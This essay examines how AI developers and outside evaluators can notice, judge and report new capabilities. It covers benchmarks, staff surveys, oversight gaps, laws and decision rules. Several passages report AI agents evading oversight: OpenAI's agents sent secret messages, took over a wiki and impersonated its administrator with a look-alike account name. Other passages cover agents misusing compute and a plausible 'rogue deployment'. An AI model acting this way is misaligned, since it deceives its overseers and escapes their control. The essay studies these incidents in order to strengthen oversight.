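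Models did badly on some tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure at designing evaluations is particularly concerning because testers will fall further behind if AI speeds up the building of models but not the building of tests.

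Long tasks are also expensive to build because people have to do them first. Having two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, and the models might learn to do the tasks reliably within a few months. Testers can save money by estimating how long a task would take a person, but then the result depends on their estimates.

Developers may also train on the kinds of tasks a benchmark contains. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an older version of the tasks, notes that only 14 fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most of those were hacking challenges or machine learning problems, which companies train on for their own reasons. Solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

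Benchmarks can overstate how well AI performs on real work. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

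These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam worked out the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's general index. But OpenAI's data also suggest a large gap. Its agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours in October, so they probably complete half of tasks that take two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible or badly described, a problem METR tries to avoid in its own tasks. Time horizons seem more useful for following the direction of progress than for predicting how much work an agent will finish in an office.

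### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. This is quick and covers real work, but the answers can be misleading. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model.

METR's May 2026 review concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

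A small sample can miss a lot of disagreement. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a researcher, as many as 18% of all employees could still think so, by the same calculation as for repeated failed attacks. A survey about replacement can also miss earlier effects. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

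The report was also difficult to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Surveys would measure AI's effect somewhat better if they asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning how much more useful work people get done, as METR's May 2026 survey of AI use did. If a researcher with AI makes ten charts in the time that one used to take, but only two are worth having, the work is ten times faster but its value has at most doubled. Speed can also understate the gain in value, when AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody would have tried before.

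### What companies could track

Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks leave important questions open, such as whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. They propose that companies and outside organisations track a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time, how research spending divides between capital and labour, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

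Data on how researchers spend their time would show which tasks are slowing the work. If coding fell from half of the working week to a tenth and reviewing took up the freed time, better coding agents would add little until reviewing also became faster. A company could collect this data every month without asking anyone to estimate a speed-up, though people would still have to record their time honestly.

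The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things such as chips and electricity instead of salaries. For example, a company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise if AI takes over work that people used to do. Accountants could check it more easily than they could check a survey. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company ran larger experiments, so it is most useful alongside data on what the compute was used for.

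Counting cases in which AI systems subvert controls is relevant to the oversight gap, because fast research is more dangerous if the agents doing it evade supervision, but it doesn't measure speed. The secret messages among OpenAI's agents would be an obvious case to include. A low count can mean that the agents behave well or that the company monitors little of their activity, so the company would also have to report how much it monitors.

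The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have helped show whether research on safeguards is speeding up too. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how a company divides its compute.

### Bottlenecks in people's work and in compute

Sceptics argue that faster coding will not speed up research much, because other work will hold it back. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tests this against Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. This is because the researcher could at most spend twice as much time on the other work. An eightfold rise is therefore incompatible with a bottleneck this strict.

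Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In one common model, output is the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, who assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Later data make that assumption look weak. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code as the 2024 average. The same formula would give 6.7 times the output. Although the baselines differ slightly, it is hard to believe that researchers became more than twice as productive in one quarter. More likely, much of the extra code was less valuable. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader says AI lets them test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as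 before.

Compute may be a tighter limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Part of progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so all of the extra progress must come from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms add about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year. Doubling the total to 1.1 would require algorithms to add 0.85, which means improving about 2.8 times as fast.

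If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute follows its previous trend, then researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about eightfold. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold. That means every part of a researcher's work, including thinking and reading, would go ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports have problems, so they only weakly support Cotra's estimate.

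Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments probably did not stay on its old path. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour would have to become about 6.5 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast with no extra compute. If compute for experiments also rose 2.8-fold, labour would need to become only 2.8 times as productive. Tadepalli estimates that AI would then account for less than 50% of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. METR is confident that compute was not the cause, but only for the compute used in training, which leaves this objection unanswered.

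Part of the disagreement is about how much progress to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the result. The distinction between faster researchers and more compute matters more for predicting future progress, because researchers' speed could keep rising with each new model, but more compute requires chips, money and electricity.

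Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It may not compound, because ideas become harder to find while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. Help from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double its former pace. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. If Tadepalli is right about compute, governments could slow the process by restricting the compute that companies use for research.

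## Noticing new capabilities inside the developer and reporting them

A developer's own staff are usually the first to see a new capability, often weeks or months before the public can use the model. This lead time is useful only if someone notices a sign of the capability, works out what it means and decides whether to stop the work. The company then has to tell people outside it who could prepare for the capability.

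### From a first sign to a report

A score that rises more than expected is the easiest sign to look for, because companies test new versions of their models all the time. But scores also vary by chance. If two versions of a model each attempt a different set of 100 tasks and succeed about half the time, their scores have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 tasks each, about 4 points is enough, and giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise further.

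A company that makes 200 such comparisons a week will see about five rises this large by chance, and staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Somebody also has to write down the expected score before the test, since almost any rise can look reasonable afterwards.

Unusual use of tools or computing power can reveal a capability that no test covers. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers be able to detect AI agents misusing compute on a large scale, for instance by starting training runs without permission. Even a small gap in the records can hide a lot of compute. If a company with 100,000 chips can account for 99% of their use, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips, or 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. But a capability that makes agents more efficient might not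 show up in compute records at all, because the agents would use less compute than before.

Staff can notice things that neither tests nor monitors look for. A researcher might find that a model has solved a problem the team had given up on. Whether anyone else hears about it depends partly on what happens to people who speak up. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay that METR published in January 2025, calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. That would help an employee who is worried but afraid to say so. An engineer who assumes that a wrong permission setting caused a strange log entry isn't worried, so an easy way to record small oddities would probably be more useful there.

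Judging what a sign means is harder than spotting it. The people who know a system best have often spent months on it and want it to succeed, while a safety team may understand the danger but not the system. The evidence may also be scattered, as it was at OpenAI. The leaders who handled the service failure there in July did not know about the agents' messages or did not see why they mattered. A shared record of unexplained events would help only if somebody regularly reads all of it.

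Even someone who judges the sign correctly may be unable or unwilling to stop the work. Most companies will let an engineer halt a job that is crashing, but halting an expensive training run because it is going strangely well is much harder, since the cost is certain and immediate and the harm may never happen. A developer could let any of several people pause a run for a day and require a senior person to approve restarting it. Each pause would add about 1% to the schedule of a 100-day run.

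Finally, the company has to report the capability. It will usually want to understand the capability first, and it may fear that a report would help competitors or alarm customers. These are understandable reasons to wait a few days, but the company can also use them to justify waiting for months.

A process can be unreliable even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. If noticing, judging, stopping and telling each succeed 80% of the time, independently, the whole process works only 41% of the time. Making one step perfect raises this to 51%, while making all four 95% reliable raises it to 81%. In practice the failures are probably not independent, because a company under pressure to release a model is likely to do several of these steps badly.

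### How automation changes the need for oversight

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They distinguish the oversight that the research needs (demand) from what a company could provide (capacity) and what it actually provides. The oversight gap is demand minus what the company actually provides.

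Suppose AI agents make 100 changes a day that need human review. The company has enough reviewers to check 80, but they are busy with a launch and check only 60. The oversight gap is 40 changes a day, and hiring more reviewers would not close it if the company kept assigning them to other work. OpenAI similarly left oversight capacity unused when it failed to run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

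Automation increases the demand for oversight because agents produce more work that needs checking. It may also raise the stakes of single decisions, if training one more model leads to a much larger jump in capability than it does today. But automation can also reduce the capacity for oversight, because a company may employ fewer researchers and those who remain may know the code less well. Chan and colleagues add that decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people whom few others could check.

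Anthropic's output of code per engineer rose 45-fold. If each piece of code still needed as much checking as before, automated review would have to do about 98% of the checking to keep each engineer's load the same. Some of the new code surely matters less than the old and needs less checking, but it is still hard to see how people could keep up by working harder.

Automated review may well be able to do much of this. AI agents leave more complete records than people do, and a program can read all of them. Automating routine work also gives researchers more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues point out that they may use that time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again. More capable agents might also make fewer mistakes than people and so need less checking.

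Chan and colleagues compare this to the change from writing instructions for a particular processor to writing in modern programming languages. Programmers now rarely look at the processor's instructions, yet their programs are more complex and mostly still do what they intended. The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on very reliable translation. A compiler translates code into those instructions by following exact rules, whereas a research agent has to interpret a vague request and can make choices that nobody considered. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a complete log is weaker evidence than it used to be.

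Reviews can also miss new capabilities because reviewers usually look for mistakes. If a model writes code that is correct, safe to run and far better than anyone thought it could write, an automated reviewer may correctly approve it without the company learning anything about the model's skill. To catch this, reviewers would have to record surprising successes as well as errors.

### Two proposals from 2025

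*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, is about models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues expect such models to become more common, because a company that has automated its own research has less reason to share its best model with customers and competitors. They recommend that developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use, test for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's) before employees start using a model, and set rules on who may use it and for what.

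The report proposes that each company create an Internal Deployment Team to monitor how people and programs use the model, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about that use. Before internal use begins, the company would write a system card describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Companies and governments would also plan together for emergencies.

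A single team would address the problem of scattered evidence, since someone who had heard about both the May messages and the June alert would have been more likely to connect them. The system card is less useful against an unrecognised capability, because it can list only what the company has found. It would at least give a government a dated record of what the company believed, which would make later surprises easier to spot. Stix and colleagues also concentrate on loss of control and the unnoticed accumulation of power, so a company that followed all their advice could still fail to notice that a model with no hidden goals was good at designing pathogens.

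Clymer and colleagues based their paper on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. They tie their recommendations to two levels of automation. A company reaches the lower level when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering, so that giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, they say, a developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that misuse compute.

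If output is proportional to the number of staff, laying off half of them would reduce output as much as giving up agents that had doubled it. By this definition, a company therefore reaches the level roughly when agents double its researchers' output. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is more than a doubling. The estimate is disputed, and a company could reduce the loss from layoffs by keeping its best people, but it still seems quite possible that at least one developer has reached this level.

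Agents reach the higher level when they could quickly improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They would need little human help and less than a hundred times the compute that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues call capabilities catastrophic if an AI system could use them to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They accept that agents may never reach this level. Before agents reach it, developers should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their most important software. Developers should also rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities, including those of models that only employees use.

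This duty to tell governments would apply once a capability existed, even if it had not yet harmed anyone, but it still depends on the developer recognising the capability. Two of the paper's suggestions for carrying out the duty avoid that dependence. Governments could test internal models continuously, and they could interview or survey a company's technical staff. An official who asked 50 engineers what had surprised them lately might hear of something that no manager had thought worth reporting. Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly once they know of a capability.

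The paper describes its two levels as aids to communication, not as triggers for action, and says that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that began preparing when the paper appeared in 2025 would not have most of them ready before 2027.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have put parts of these proposals into practice. Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before employees use a model. Both resemble the early testing that Stix and colleagues recommend, but neither is designed to discover new skills.

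Companies have also become more open about incidents. OpenAI's September 2026 reports on its agents' misconduct included a timeline with the warnings its staff had missed, so other developers can check their records for similar signs. Disclosure has still been slow. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. On May 26, they began impersonating one of its administrators, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced the Latin "e". The public heard about this in early September, more than three months later. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for much of that time.

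Incident reports also come only after something has gone wrong. If the agents had worked out how to pool their efforts but never left OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had much less reason to publish anything, even though the capability would have been the same. Developers could learn more from one another if they also reported surprising successes that did no harm.

Some commitments now involve outsiders. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can still interpret these promises in its own favor when a release is due.

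### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Incidents that a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; other catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
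| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has happened |
| EU, code of practice under the AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

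SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

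The summary may prompt a company to look at its internal models more regularly, but it contains only what the company has assessed. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly and reasonably believes its model is harmless can say so without breaking that rule.

The duty to report incidents would rarely reveal an unrecognised capability either, because most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. In the one exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. This might not cover the secret messages among OpenAI's agents. Some were sent during tests, though these were tests of hacking rather than secret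 cooperation, and lawyers could dispute whether the messages were deception at all.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to let them report anonymously within the company. This part of the law is the most likely to reveal a capability that managers have misjudged. However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices something odd might have to rely on more general employment law.

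New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The shorter deadline makes a limited difference because noticing an incident can take longer than either law allows for reporting it. OpenAI connected the evidence on July 20, 69 days after the agents' first known message. If both laws had been in force and the incident had qualified under both, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by July 23 and to California by August 4, 12 days later.

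The EU's rules come closest to requiring a search for unknown capabilities. The code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. The effect of these commitments will depend on how seriously developers carry them out, since a weak search can satisfy the wording.

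The AI Act also has one trigger that does not depend on anyone recognising a capability. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission then knows that a powerful model is coming, but not what it can do. This signal becomes weaker if automated research finds ways to get more capability out of less compute. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

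The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", but that phrase doesn't specify whether developers would have to report new capabilities. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Ro Khanna had proposed certifying new models, making companies liable for harm and creating a federal agency.

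A pause would prevent some capabilities from arising, but it would not uncover those that models already have. Certification, like any test before release, would come late and could cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Liability gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. But if courts held companies liable only for dangers they knew about, liability could also discourage them from looking.

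Several of the state legislators behind the existing laws seem dissatisfied with the present situation, and call the recent behaviour of AI agents alarming (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Painter told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do (2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A duty to report surprising capabilities, and not only harmful incidents, would give policymakers more of this information. But "surprising" is hard to define in law, and an agency could receive thousands of trivial reports.

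Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on subjects such as AI systems' attempts to subvert controls and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. To protect trade secrets, a government might publish only industry-wide totals. These would help track trends but could easily hide a sudden change at one company, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

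### Outside assessment of unreleased models

Outside evaluators who can examine a company's unreleased models do not have to wait for its reports. In October 2026, METR argued for this kind of assessment in a proposal on how to keep the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, meaning that people could no longer correct AI systems or shut them down.

METR had already tried the idea at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

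What evaluators can find depends heavily on their terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. An evaluator in that position can find faults in a company's reasoning but will hardly ever discover a capability the company has missed, because the company chose the evidence.

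Anthropic announced broader access on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero's French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

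Embedded evaluators can read logs and talk to engineers, so they might notice something that nobody put in a report. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report gives some grounds for optimism. Using private data, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic did about whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. But both were examining a known question, the pace of research. Nobody has yet shown that embedded evaluators can find a capability that neither they nor the company had thought of.

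### Objections about secrecy, cost and independence

Secrecy is the objection that companies raise most often. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing it with evaluators also gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

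Evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting what each person knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. These limits make leaks less likely, but they might also prevent staff from connecting two pieces of evidence, so an evaluator that restricts information too tightly could repeat OpenAI's mistake.

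Secrecy also limits what the public learns. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR could say that the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the removed material was hard even to describe. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is an improvement on a report that conceals its gaps.

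Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks auditing is not enough, because it works when there are settled standards to audit against, and the study of loss of control has none. Companies do not make precise, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks researchers cannot develop such standards while they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

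This argument is especially strong for capabilities that nobody has recognised. An evaluator can make a good case for publishing evidence of a known danger, but it cannot explain why an odd result matters if no one understands it yet. An outside specialist might see the significance at once. But full openness would also help competitors and attackers, and a result like the HAWK attack would be dangerous to publish if it applied to a system in use. A company and its evaluators could agree beforehand to publish a set of measurements whatever the results, so that the company could not hold back only the unwelcome ones.

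Outside assessment seems more manageable, at least in staffing. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks. Doing the same at four companies every quarter would take about 440 weeks of work a year, or roughly nine full-time employees. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford nine people, but finding them may be harder. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from within METR that it and similar groups feel badly under-resourced for the pace of AI development, and that METR is struggling to build benchmarks quickly enough.

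Companies also have to put work into external evaluations. In an older forum discussion, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a commenter who appears to have been involved explains why Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant engineering support. Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, so keeping a model running reliably for outsiders, with proper access controls, was a nuisance. Both organisations also kept changing their contact people. The commenter proposed that at least one person at METR should get access to any model that ten or more people at a company could use. Evaluators who use the same tools as employees should need less special support, though someone still has to answer their questions.

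A different objection is that evaluators like METR cannot really hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

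Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote this, which answers part of the criticism. Social ties may also do less harm to discovery than to judgement, because an engineer is more likely to mention an odd result to someone they know. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them when they find something inconvenient.

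## Deciding when to act before the evidence is conclusive

When staff or outside evaluators find signs of a dangerous capability, the developer has to decide how much evidence it needs before doing something costly, such as delaying a release. Companies write safety frameworks partly to settle this before they have a finished model waiting to be released.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold consists of a description of the capability, a way to judge whether a model has it, and the safeguards the developer will put in place if it does. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include precautions against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers.

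The evidence is harder to specify. Until October 2024, Anthropic's framework prescribed a fixed safety margin for its tests. The company then replaced this with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, and it now says it can't give much advance detail on which evaluations it will rely on. This avoids tying the company to tests that go out of date, but it leaves a lot to judgement. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and the company's case that they could not automate research rested mainly on the 16-person staff survey that METR found inadequate.

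A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is broader than one for weapons or hacking, which covers only a danger that somebody has already named. Anthropic has such a threshold because faster research could make all the other dangers in its policy, and some not listed there, develop very quickly. The threshold therefore gives a developer grounds to strengthen its safeguards before anyone knows which capability will come next.

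Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds of this kind. The wording below comes from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full automation | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost |
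| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | The company would "observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly in large part because of AI |
| OpenAI | High | The effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | There is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
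| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | The use of AI has left progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | A model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at a similar cost |

The companies' definitions of full automation are fairly similar, but their thresholds for the pace of progress differ a lot. If AI made a company progress three times as fast as in 2024, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff would have to decide what counts as a substantial speed-up.

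The companies' planned responses also differ. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's mainly recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular alignment assessments. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

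Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding condition than it sounds. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. A company that doubled its pace would make two years of this progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which normally takes three years.

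In July, Anthropic also clarified that its threshold is not met when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and that AI restores the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace, but to meet the threshold the pace must also be double the fastest that the company sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that a trend which AI merely sustains may not lead to further acceleration. That seems right about speed, but the company in this example depends on AI for half of its progress, and the threshold would not reflect the oversight difficulties that this brings.

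### Waiting for proof or acting on doubt

A framework also has to specify what happens while the evidence is incomplete. It can require action either once someone has shown that a model has the capability or once the developer can no longer rule it out.

A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability will restrict few harmless models, but it will be unprotected for as long as its tests fail to bring the capability out. Acting on doubt is better suited to capabilities that are easy to miss, because the developer doesn't need to have found the best scaffold or prompt, only to admit that someone else might. But ruling a capability out is difficult, as the arithmetic of repeated failures showed, and it gets harder as models reach the top of the tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports because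 its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that acts on every doubt may eventually have to treat all its new models as dangerous.

Developers can match their response to how sure they are of the danger. They might pause for a few days after a weak warning sign, limit access after a stronger one, and stop development only when they are fairly sure.

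### A simple decision rule and where it fails

The usual way to compare such choices is to act if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm if the developer does nothing, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of acting. If there is a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 units. That exceeds a cost of 10, so the developer should act, even though the harm will probably never happen. With these figures it should act whenever the probability is above 10/1,000, or 1%. A cheaper response is worthwhile at lower probabilities. If limiting access to a model costs only 2 units and works as well, the developer should do it at anything above 0.2%.

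The rule assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If a safeguard prevents only 40% of it, the benefit falls from 20 units to 8, which is less than the cost of 10.

A larger problem is that nobody knows *p*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but a capability that has never existed has no such record. Suppose one specialist puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, so the expected harm is either 1 unit or 100. A developer that trusts them equally would average these to 50.5 units and should act, which means the more worried specialist has in effect made the decision. But someone who imagines a harm of a billion units can justify a cost of 10 with a probability of one in ten million, and nobody can show that a probability is lower than that. The rule is useful only when some evidence supports the probability, such as a jump in a closely related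 skill.

The rule also treats one loss of 1,000 units as equal to ten losses of 100. A society can recover from ten moderate disasters and learn from each, but some harm cannot be undone. For example, a company can't recall a stolen model or make people forget a published method. Small risks also add up. A developer that makes 50 decisions, each with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe, is below the 1% limit every time, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36%. Looking at each decision separately hides this cumulative risk. If the first catastrophe would destroy everything the developer is trying to protect, *H* is far larger than 1,000.

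Finally, the rule leaves out the option to wait and learn more. Suppose the developer can hold a model back for a short time, at a loss of 1 unit, while it runs a test that always gives the right answer. It then acts, losing another 10 units, only in the 2% of cases where the model is dangerous. The expected loss is 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.2 units, which is much lower than the expected loss from acting at once (10) or doing nothing (20).

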